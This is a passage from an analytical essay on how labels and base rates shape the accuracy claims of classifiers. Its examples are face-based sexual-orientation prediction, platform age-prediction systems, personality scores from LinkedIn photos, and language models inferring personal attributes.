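| Men selected | Gay men among them | Precision | Share of the 70 gay men found | Gay men expected in a random selection |
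|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% | 7 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% | 0.7 |

Kosinski and Wang point out that even a perfect classifier would have put 30 straight men in the top 100, because the sample included only 70 gay men. The actual top 100 included 53 straight men, so 23 of them held places that a perfect classifier would have given to gay men.

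In the simulation, fewer than half of the 100 men the model ranked highest were gay, but more than half of the top 30 and nine of the top 10 were. Gelman and colleagues write that the study's results do not suggest that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. This is right for the top 100, but not for the top 30 or top 10 if the simulation is a fair model of the population. Eric Siegel makes a similar overstatement in Scientific American's *The Media’s Coverage of AI is Bogus*. He correctly describes the trade-off for the top 100, where the model finds two-thirds of the gay men but is wrong about more than half of those it flags. But he also writes that the model cannot "tell" with confidence for any given photograph, which the top 10 results contradict.

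The figure of nine out of ten is imprecise, however, because it is based on only ten men. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The dataset also had only 327 straight men with five usable photos, so the simulation seems to have reached 930 by using many of them more than once. Repeating people is a legitimate way to change the base rate, and *Performance metrics in machine learning* describes an example that repeats each negative case 99 times. But repetition adds no new faces, so the presence or absence of a few unusual straight men could change the top of the list considerably.

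### The same ranking with one photo

The simulation used the model's best result. For men with one photo each, the two-bell-curve model gives an estimate in four steps.

1. Find the gap between the classes. An AUC of .81 corresponds to a point .878 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. Multiplying by √2 gives a gap of 1.24 standard deviations between the average scores of gay and straight men.
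2. Set the straight men's average score at 0 and the gay men's at 1.24, both with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the threshold that selects 100 of the 1,000 men. A threshold of 1.3 selects 123 and one of 1.6 selects 76. Trying values in between leads to about 1.435.
4. Count the men above it. About 7.6% of the 930 straight men score above 1.435, which is 70 men. The threshold is only .19 above the gay men's average, so about 42% of the 70 gay men score above it, which is 30 men.

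Precision in the top 100 is therefore about 30%, compared with 47% for five photos. Applying the same steps to an AUC of .91 shows how well the model matches the simulation.

| Men selected | Gay men, simulation with AUC .91 | Gay men, bell curves with AUC .91 | Gay men, bell curves with AUC .81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 44 | 30 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The close match makes the one-photo estimates credible, though nobody has checked them against the individual scores. For women with one photo (AUC = .71), the model gives an estimate of only about 20 lesbians in the top 100 at the same base rate.

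The 7% base rate may be too high. In the US surveys that Bennett and colleagues pooled, only 3.4% of men identified as gay or bisexual. Wang and Kosinski also left out bisexual people, so the share of men who would get their "gay" label could be well below 7%. The next table changes only the base rate and keeps the thresholds that select the top 100 men at a base rate of 7%.

| Base rate | Precision, five photos (AUC .91) | Precision, one photo (AUC .81) |
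|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 85% |
| 7% | 47% | 30% |
| 4% | 33% | 19% |
| 2% | 19% | 10% |

### Is a sevenfold gain a threat?

Kosinski and Wang reply that low precision does not make the classifier harmless. A random sample of 100 men would include seven gay men, while the 100 men the classifier ranked highest included 47, a nearly sevenfold improvement. The improvement was elevenfold for the top 30 and thirteenfold for the top ten.

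They also answer the objection that calling everyone straight would be more accurate. They accept that this would classify 93% of people correctly, compared with 91% for their best model, but argue that overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a search for a small group. Their argument is sound, but they concede too much, because the 91% is an AUC, which is not the share of people classified correctly. In the simulation, flagging the top 100 classifies 924 of the 1,000 men correctly, slightly fewer than the 930 for calling everyone straight. Flagging only the top 30 classifies 946 correctly, which is more accurate than calling everyone straight.

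The gain over random selection depends on the base rate, just as precision does. It cannot exceed 1/*p*, where *p* is the base rate, so the maximum is about 14 at a base rate of 7% and 2 at 50%. When Baygin and colleagues lowered the base rate from 50% to 5%, average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from .918 to .463, but it rose from about twice the level expected from guessing to about nine times. Reporting only the gain, or only the precision, can therefore make the same classifier sound much better or worse.

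The share of gay men whom the classifier finds matters more than either figure for judging the threat to them. If a hostile government investigated the top 100 men in the simulation, a gay man's risk of being on the list would be 67%, compared with 10% if the government chose at random. A straight man's risk would fall from 10% to 5.7%, but straight men would still be the majority of those investigated, and a wrong accusation can be just as dangerous. Jim Halloran of the gay rights organisation GLAAD raised this danger to straight people in *Row over AI that 'identifies gay faces'*, a BBC report.

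Kosinski and Wang are right that a classifier can threaten a group while being wrong about most of the people it flags. Their comparison with mammograms, which they describe as 85% accurate, is less helpful because a suspicious mammogram normally leads to further tests that can clear the patient, while a man the police suspect of being gay may have no way to prove them wrong.

### The assumption behind every figure

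All these calculations change only the base rate. They assume that gay men in the population have the same distribution of scores as gay men in the dataset, and that the same is true of straight men. *Performance metrics in machine learning* states this condition in an example, where the AUC is the same at base rates of 50% and 1% because each class's distribution of scores is the same at both. In a real population, the distributions could differ for several reasons.

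Many gay men were never in the dataset. Suppose that 36.5% of gay men conceal their orientation, as in Pachankis and Bränström's projection for Northern and Western Europe, and that these men get the same scores as straight men. At the threshold for the top 100 in the simulation, the classifier would then flag about 31 gay men and 53 straight men per 1,000, for a precision of 37%. If 83% concealed it, the classifier would flag about 11 gay men and 53 straight men, for a precision of 18%. Those 11 would be only 16% of gay men, so the gain over random selection would also be much smaller.

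Changes among straight men can reduce precision even more because straight men are so numerous. The threshold for the top 100 flags 5.7% of straight men. If straight men outside the dating site took slightly different photos and the figure rose to 11.4%, precision would fall from 47% to 31%. The share of gay men found would have to fall from 67% to 34% to reduce precision by the same amount.

Wrong labels can make the estimated precision too low or too high. If 1% of the men labelled straight in the simulation were really gay, and they scored like other gay men, about six of the 53 apparent mistakes in the top 100 would actually be correct classifications. But if some men were mislabelled as gay for a reason that also affected their scores, some of the 47 apparent successes would be mistakes.

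The distributions may also change over time. *Your lallies look like darts, and you’ve got nanti carts* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, argues that a system for detecting gay people who are not trying to signal their orientation would need examples of the many ways gay people present themselves. These ways differ by place, culture, race and class, and what they signal changes from decade to decade. A classifier trained on one site's photos from one period lacks that range of examples.

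Replacing the assumption with evidence requires scoring a random sample of the population and then establishing who in it has the attribute. The sample would need to be large, because at a base rate of 4% it would take 2,500 people to get about 100 gay participants. Gelman and colleagues suggest an easier experiment, testing judges on a set of photos in which only 4% of the people are gay. That would show how judges perform when gay people are rare, but it would not make the photos representative of the population.

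### How the pair disappeared from the headlines

Early news coverage omitted most of these conditions. The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, the first report, explained that the 81% came from showing the model one photo each of a gay man and a straight man. It also reported the 47 out of 100 and warned that accuracy would be much lower outside the laboratory.

News reports omitted that the model was choosing between two people, one gay and one straight. PinkNews' *Artificial Intelligence can now work out whether you're gay or straight* (2017) cited The Economist but reported that the model "accurately predicted the person's sexuality in 81% of cases". The Next Web's *This AI knows whether you're gay or straight* (2017) reported "81 percent accuracy" from a single photo and gave 74% for women, although the published figure was 71%. Siegel quotes Newsweek as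 saying that artificial intelligence can "now tell whether you are gay or straight".

Readers of these versions would expect the classifier to be correct for 81 of every 100 men. Under the bell-curve model, a threshold that is equally accurate for both classes classifies only 73% of each correctly. Applied to 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay, it would flag about 51 gay men and 249 straight men as gay, so 83% of the men flagged would be straight.

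The BBC described the pair test correctly, but said of the simulation only that the model missed 23 of the 70 gay men when it chose 100 men. Readers could easily have missed that 53 of the men it chose were straight. James Vincent, in The Verge, reported that the model chose 47 gay men and 53 straight men, and explained why being right about 81% of pairs is different from being right about 81% of people.

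Calling Bullshit blames the news reports for the confusion and considers the original paper "pretty clear", while Siegel blames the researchers for calling an AUC "accuracy". Siegel has the better case, at least for the sentence that The Verge quotes from the paper. According to that sentence, the software, given "a single facial image", could distinguish gay from heterosexual men "in 81 percent of cases". It does not state that each case involves two men. Gelman and colleagues, who were criticising the study, also apparently treated the AUCs as accuracy when they wrote that the algorithm classified orientation correctly in "70 to 80 percent" of the test data.

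Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, reads the study as showing that deep neural networks can, in some situations, tell some photos of a dating site's gay users from some photos of its heterosexual users. He argues that it does not support the original headline. Some critics went too far in the other direction. Thorpe, writing for Bustle, quotes GLAAD's statement that "technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation", and Howard argues that the study does not support this kind of denial either.

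### A sentence that includes the conditions

Howard's wording is accurate about whose photos the model compared, but it doesn't tell a reader how well the model did or what would happen in a population. A fuller statement needs the label, the source of the data, the comparison and the base rate. This template has a place for each, with the parts to fill in shown in italics:

> Among *the people in the dataset and where they came from*, the model, given *the input for each person*, scored the person labelled *A* above the person labelled *B* in *AUC × 100*% of pairs. If *base rate*% of *the population* had label *A*, and scores followed the same pattern there as in the dataset, about *precision*% of the people flagged at *the chosen threshold* would have label *A*, and the model would miss *100 − recall*% of the people with that label.

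For Wang and Kosinski's one-photo result, it becomes:

Given one photo each of a man seeking men and a man seeking women, the model scored the man seeking men higher in 81% of pairs. The men were white American users of one dating site who had posted clear portraits. If 7% of men in a population had the label "seeking men", and scores followed the same pattern there as on the site, about 30% of the men in the top-scoring tenth would have that label, and about 58% of the men with that label would score below the top tenth.

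A journalist could shorten this for a headline to "In a test on one dating site, software picked out the man seeking men in 81% of pairs". The label should be the last detail cut, because without it a reader could think that Ernala and colleagues' model, which finds followers of a support organisation, detects schizophrenia.

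## Age, personality and chatbot inferences in current systems

Social media companies and chatbot makers run programs that guess users' ages from their behaviour. Age has a definite true value, whereas people might dispute what a correct label would be for personality or sexual orientation. But a company usually knows only the date of birth each user typed in, and it needs the program because some of those dates are false.

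### What the companies disclose about their labels

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described its labels in the most detail. *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (Meta, 2021) explains that the company trains its technology on signals including the age users gave and the ages friends mention in birthday messages, such as "Happy 21st Bday!" A post by Meta (2022) describes a model that separates adults from teenagers aged 13 to 17, using information such as when someone created an account and what content they interact with. To test it, staff read birthday posts with identifying details removed and judge whether each came from an adult or a teenager.

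In April 2025, Meta began US tests of a system that looks for teenagers whose Instagram accounts list adult birthdays, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI is now policing teen birthdays on Instagram* (2025). The system also uses birthday messages, but Meta may have changed the training and test labels since 2022.

Google has estimated ages in Europe since 2020. It runs an account through its model when the user claims to be 18 or older, according to its *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* lists searches and the categories of videos watched on YouTube among the signals for Google's US model.

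OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals for predicting a ChatGPT user's age: how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how their use changes over time, and their stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of the user's conversations. Neither document says what labels OpenAI used for training or how often the model is wrong.

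The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), contacted six organisations and found that four infer ages from behaviour. According to the ICO's *Annex*, these platforms train and test their models on information that users generate or provide. Some also compare the results with outside records, such as data from credit reference agencies. None of the platforms gave the ICO their error rates or the thresholds they use to judge accuracy.

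Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age-detection system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The meaning of that figure depends on how OpenAI knew which users were minors. If they were teenagers who had given their real ages, the test left out those who had given false ones, whom the system most needs to catch. The figure also doesn't measure how often adults are classified as minors, an error that TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes from the complaints of adults stuck in teen mode.

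### How many children have an adult's date of birth

The best figures on false ages come from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Its *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) reports that a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it. In August 2024 the figure was 22%, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. Ofcom changed its questions in 2023, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. The 22% is the share of children with an adult age on at least one platform, so it is not the error rate for any single company's data.

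Ofcom describes its result in *Children's user ages 2024 wave 3 chart pack* as a minimum. It has since cancelled the next round because, according to *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, the method is "no longer feasible" now that the online landscape has changed. Anyone estimating the label error rate of a current system therefore has to rely on old figures.

A child's account can list an adult's age even if the child never claimed to be an adult. Most platforms require users to be at least 13, but in 2022 Ofcom found that 60% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used the large platforms had their own profiles. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to get an account will be listed as 18 at age 15.

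An account's date of birth can also be correct for its owner but wrong for the person using it. B&T's *80% of children aged 8-12 use social media* reports figures from eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator. Among children below the minimum age, 54% used a parent's or carer's account and 36% had their own. A parent's account is correctly labelled "adult", but its viewing history may be mostly the child's. A classifier trained on that history would learn to associate children's viewing habits, such as watching cartoons after school, with adults.

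### Why false ages are label bias

Suppose 200 people watch a video series, and 150 of them are children. If everyone gives their true age, 75% of the viewers are labeled "child", and a model given only the fact that someone watches the series will estimate a 75% chance that they are a child. The next table shows what happens as more of the children claim to be adults.

| Child viewers with an adult date of birth | Viewers labelled "child" | Share of all viewers |
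|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 75% |
| 22% | 117 | 59% |
| 40% | 90 | 45% |
| 60% | 60 | 30% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model classifies every viewer as a child in the first two rows and as an adult in the last two, although the series has the same audience in every row. Children who claimed to be adults were labelled as adults in the training data, so the model learned to associate watching the series with adults and misclassifies the children who gave their real age.

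Testing a classifier against the same user-reported labels hides the errors they cause. In the 40% row, treating everyone as an adult agrees with 110 of the 200 labels but is correct for only 50 people.

If *f* is the share of children with adult dates of birth, and no adults pose as children, then for people with any given behaviour

share labelled "child" = (1 − *f*) × true share of children

If *f* were the same for every kind of behaviour, the label errors would be random and the ranking of users would not change. The company could easily correct for *f* by lowering the cut-off. With *f* at 22%, every probability would shrink to 78% of its true value, so the cut-off would drop from 50% to 39%.

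In practice, *f* is likely to vary with behaviour. Suppose children actually hold 60% of the accounts in each of two groups. If 10% of the children in the first group and 50% in the second have adult dates of birth on their accounts, the share labelled as children is 54% in the first group and 30% in the second. A model trained on these labels ranks the second group as much more adult than the first, and no single cut-off can correct that.

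The age of the account could easily produce such a difference. Children who joined at ten with a false birth date have older accounts than children who waited until they were 13, and their declared ages reach 18 too early. Both Meta and OpenAI use the age of the account as a signal. A model trained on declared ages could learn to classify teenagers with five-year-old accounts as adults, partly because so many of them are mislabeled.

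Children who declare adult dates of birth would barely change a classifier's overall score. Suppose a platform has 800 adults and 200 children, and 44 of the children (22%) declare adult dates of birth. Only about 5% of the accounts labelled "adult" would be wrong. If those 44 children behave like other children, a model with a true AUC of .90 would score .88 against the declared ages, by the formula for random error.

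But the company already knows the declared ages, and it built the model to find the 44 children whose accounts have an adult date of birth. A model that reproduced every declared age would have an AUC of 1 and find none of them. The relevant score for this task is the share of children the model finds among accounts with an adult date of birth, which cannot be calculated from declared ages.

### Birthday messages

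A birthday message is in one respect a better label than a self-reported age, because the friend who wrote it probably knows the user's real age. But relying on these messages introduces selection bias, since only users whose friends write to them on the platform receive them, and friends are more likely to mention the user's age at 18 or 21 than at 16 or 23. The dataset also leaves out users who have few friends, have new accounts or regularly delete posts.

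Suppose 30% of teenagers on a platform have a birthday message that gives their age. These teenagers are sociable and active, and the model finds 90% of them but only 60% of the others. A test based on birthday messages would suggest that the model finds 90% of all teenagers, while the true figure would be 69%.

Meta says it has a framework for making its test data representative of its users, but does not explain how the framework works. It also rightly evaluates the model separately for new users with little history and for each country. Meta says that collecting enough labels in a new language can take years, so the checks are probably weakest where it has the fewest reviewers.

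The test can also leak part of the answer to the model. This happens if staff use birthday posts to decide the right answer and the model's input includes birthday messages. The model could then do well on these accounts and badly on accounts without such messages. Removing every birthday message from the input before scoring would show how much the model can infer from everything else.

### Documents and selfies

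An identity document gives a date of birth that a child cannot simply make up, but the people who show one are not representative of users as a whole. On ChatGPT, an adult whom the model has placed in teen mode has a reason to verify their age, while a 15-year-old whom it has classified as an adult does not. Verification records would therefore include many of the misclassified adults but hardly any of the misclassified children.

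If OpenAI retrained its model on those records alone, nearly every correction would move an account from "under 18" to "adult", and the model would gradually get worse at finding children. OpenAI does not say whether it uses the records this way. It does say that it stops predicting the age of users who have verified it. Unless it scores those accounts separately, its measurements will leave out the users whose ages it knows best.

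Appeals also undercount adults wrongly flagged as minors, because some will not bother to verify their age and others will not want to hand over a document. Suppose the model flags 1,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to adults, and 150 of those adults verify their age. Counting only successful appeals would put the share of wrong flags at 15%, when the true figure is 20%.

Documents are also scarce among the people whose ages matter most. Meta points out that many people, particularly the young, have no government ID. Credit reference agencies mostly hold records on adults. A credit record can confirm that an account belongs to a 40-year-old, but the lack of a record does not show that somebody is 15.

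Regulation is producing many more verified ages. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts over 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The users checked are not a random sample, because five of the social media services Ofcom analysed check only users who want to see restricted content, and those five checked a small share of their users.

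Many of these age checks use a selfie instead of a document. Persona, which verifies ages for OpenAI, may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. When a user submits only a selfie, another classifier estimates their age, so a "verified" age can be a prediction.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) examined the data behind these facial classifiers. Interviewees said that datasets of children's faces contain at most a few hundred children, and they doubted the age labels in public datasets. A company that trains a behavioural model on ages estimated from selfies could therefore inherit errors from photos it has never seen.

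The same study cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the best algorithm for 6- to 17-year-olds was off by an average of 2.0 years on good-quality visa photos. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 2.0 years means a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. This gives the following chances of passing as old enough:

| True age | Estimated as 18 or over | Estimated as 25 or over |
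|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 17 | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 79% | 2% |

The last column shows why shops and some websites ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. Almost no children pass, but 98% of 20-year-olds have to show a document. Using a cut-off of 25 to label training data would produce an adult class with very few children in it, but also hardly anyone aged 18 to 22. The model would then learn to separate teenagers from people in their thirties, and its score would not measure well how it performs at the ages where the decision is difficult.

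A better test set would come from a survey of households. Parents would confirm the ages of everyone in the home, family members would give researchers access to their accounts, and the researchers would withhold the ages from the model. The survey could include children who use a parent's account or whose own account lists a false date of birth. It would be expensive, and families who agreed to take part might supervise their children more closely than other families.

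### Counting children without identifying them

Ofcom checked age models without knowing any individual's age. It asked four social media services that rely on age inference how many users they were treating as children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children use each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that those services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users.

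Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom's estimates include people who use a service without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Two of the four services said they restrict what logged-out users can see, so a child they had not counted could still have some protection.

Comparing the number of users a model flags as children with the number of child users can hide errors, because adults flagged wrongly offset children missed. Suppose a service has a million child users and applies its protections to 800,000 people, of whom 100,000 are adults. The totals suggest that it has missed 20% of the children, but it has protected only 700,000 of them and so missed 30%. A large shortfall is therefore good evidence that a model misses children, but matching totals would not show that it works.

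Ofcom's figures for dating services show how misleading a detection rate can be. Of the users who passed an age check on four such services between July and November 2025, under 0.04% were later identified as children through user reports or automated detection. Yet 12% of the 15- to 17-year-olds in an online panel visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps that December. Some of these visitors may have failed the age check, and the panel included only 118 teenagers of that age, giving a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But the 0.04% includes only the children who were detected, and Ofcom acknowledges that it could mean either that few children get in or that the services rarely detect those who do.

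In response to the result for social media, Ofcom now urges services to replace age inference or add another method, unless they can produce reliable evidence that their models are highly effective. Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, says children's social media use has fallen only modestly because of platforms' "ineffective implementation of age assurance", according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*.

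### A 13-year-old with an adult account

How a system handles uncertain cases can matter as much as its accuracy. Most of the platforms that answered the ICO use the declared age when their model's result is inconclusive, and only one treats the user as under 18. Where a platform uses the declared age, a child who gave an adult date of birth and has little activity gets the adult version of the service, which the model was meant to prevent. The fastest model that tailors what users see took at least 4.2 days to assign an age.

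OpenAI describes the more cautious policy for ChatGPT, which is to default to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) adds that users go into teen mode automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would switch accounts registered to adults to teen mode. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that none of the accounts switched over many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

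The model may give a lot of weight to the stated age. This could easily happen if OpenAI trained it mainly on users who had told the truth, because their stated ages are always right. Another possible explanation is that the testers' other behaviour, such as when they were active, looked adult. The institute's result does not distinguish between these explanations or give an error rate for real teenagers. It does show that plainly stating an age in the conversation did not change how these accounts were classified, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to teen mode when in doubt.

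Registering pairs of accounts would be more informative. Both accounts in a pair would send the same messages at the same times, but one would have a stated age of 16 and the other 30. Because a stated age of 16 triggers teen mode by itself, only OpenAI could run the full comparison, by checking the model's scores with the stated age removed.

### Personality scores from LinkedIn photos

Companies at least have a declared age for each user, but some recent personality research has no label at all for the people it studies. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue (2025) used software to score the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 MBA graduates on the Big Five personality traits, producing what they call the "Photo Big 5". The scores predicted the graduates' business school rank, pay, seniority and later job moves. They correlated only modestly with grades and test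 scores, and improved predictions of career outcomes about as much as those measures did.

The labels come from a different group of people. In *Assessing the Big Five Personality Traits Using Real-Life Static Facial Images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained the underlying type of model on 12,447 volunteers, who filled in a personality questionnaire online and uploaded 31,367 photos of themselves. On people held out from training, the average correlation between predicted and reported traits was .24. Given two random people, the model would correctly identify which one had reported more of a trait 58% of the time.

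A correlation of .24 means the questionnaire answers account for about 6% of the variation in the photo scores. The other 94% could come from factors such as grooming, expression, lighting, age or attractiveness, as well as noise. The share may differ for MBA graduates, who chose their photos for employers rather than for a personality test.

This limits how much of the career result personality can explain. If a photo score were related to pay only through the trait that the questionnaire measures, then

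correlation of score with pay = correlation of score with trait × correlation of trait with pay

Suppose a trait has a correlation of .15 with pay. The photo score's correlation with pay would then be only .24 × .15, or about .04. With 96,000 people, even a correlation that small is easy to detect. A much larger one would suggest that the score also reflected other things that matter for pay.

Photo scores may predict graduates' pay because employers can see the photos too. If recruiters prefer people who look organised, a score based on looking organised will predict pay whether or not those people are organised. Controlling for attractiveness or ethnicity can rule out those explanations, but it cannot show that the remaining link reflects personality. A better check would be to give the personality questionnaire to a few thousand of the graduates and test whether their answers explain the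 link between their photo scores and their careers.

Guenzel and colleagues suggest that photo scores may be harder to manipulate than survey answers. This may hold only while applicants don't know about the scoring, since anyone can replace a profile picture. They also warn that using the scores in hiring would raise concerns about statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group they resemble. The scores identify the more conscientious of two people 58% of the time, so an employer relying on them would often reject the more conscientious applicant.

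### When labels serve only as test answers

General-purpose language models can guess a person's attributes without training on labelled examples of the task. False dates of birth or biased questionnaires therefore can't distort the training in the ways described above, although the models have learned many stereotypes from their training text. Their measured accuracy still depends on the labels, because researchers check the guesses against them.

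In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues used labels from human readers, who went through the comments of 520 Reddit users and recorded attributes such as location, income and sex where they could infer them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the readers' labels on its first guess about 85% of the time. That figure leaves out users whose attributes the readers could not infer from their comments, so it does not apply to a random user.

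Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) avoided using real people's data in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* by giving language models made-up profiles and having them write comments in character. The correct labels are known from the profiles, but they describe only the invented characters. If one model writes a 60-year-old farmer according to a stereotype and another uses the same stereotype to guess the character's age, the second model will score well without being able to recognise real 60-year-old farmers.

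| Source of the answers | Example | Main reason the score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People's public statements | Lee and colleagues, on politics | People who state an attribute may be easier to classify |
| A survey | Alizadeh and colleagues, on politics, gender, age and class | People who agree to share their accounts may be unusual |
| Readers' guesses | Staab and colleagues | The model and the readers may make the same mistakes |
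| Invented profiles | Yukhymenko and colleagues | The writing may follow stereotypes that the model shares |

In the politics results described earlier, GPT-4o scored higher on open partisans than on survey participants. The source of the answers may explain part of this gap, though the tasks also differed.

Agreement with human guesses is a particularly poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose an attribute has two possible values, human readers are right about 70% of people, and a model agrees with the readers about 90% of people. When the model and the readers disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60%, if the readers are right in every disagreement, to 80%, if the model is.

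For faces, the gap can be even wider, because people agree on who looks trustworthy or clever much more readily than they can tell who is. The internet text and pictures used to train a vision model contain many such impressions, and the model could reproduce them almost perfectly even if it could not predict a person's actual character. Chen and colleagues' term "apparent" personality also suits a chatbot's description of someone's character from a photo, unless someone has checked the description against the person's own answers.
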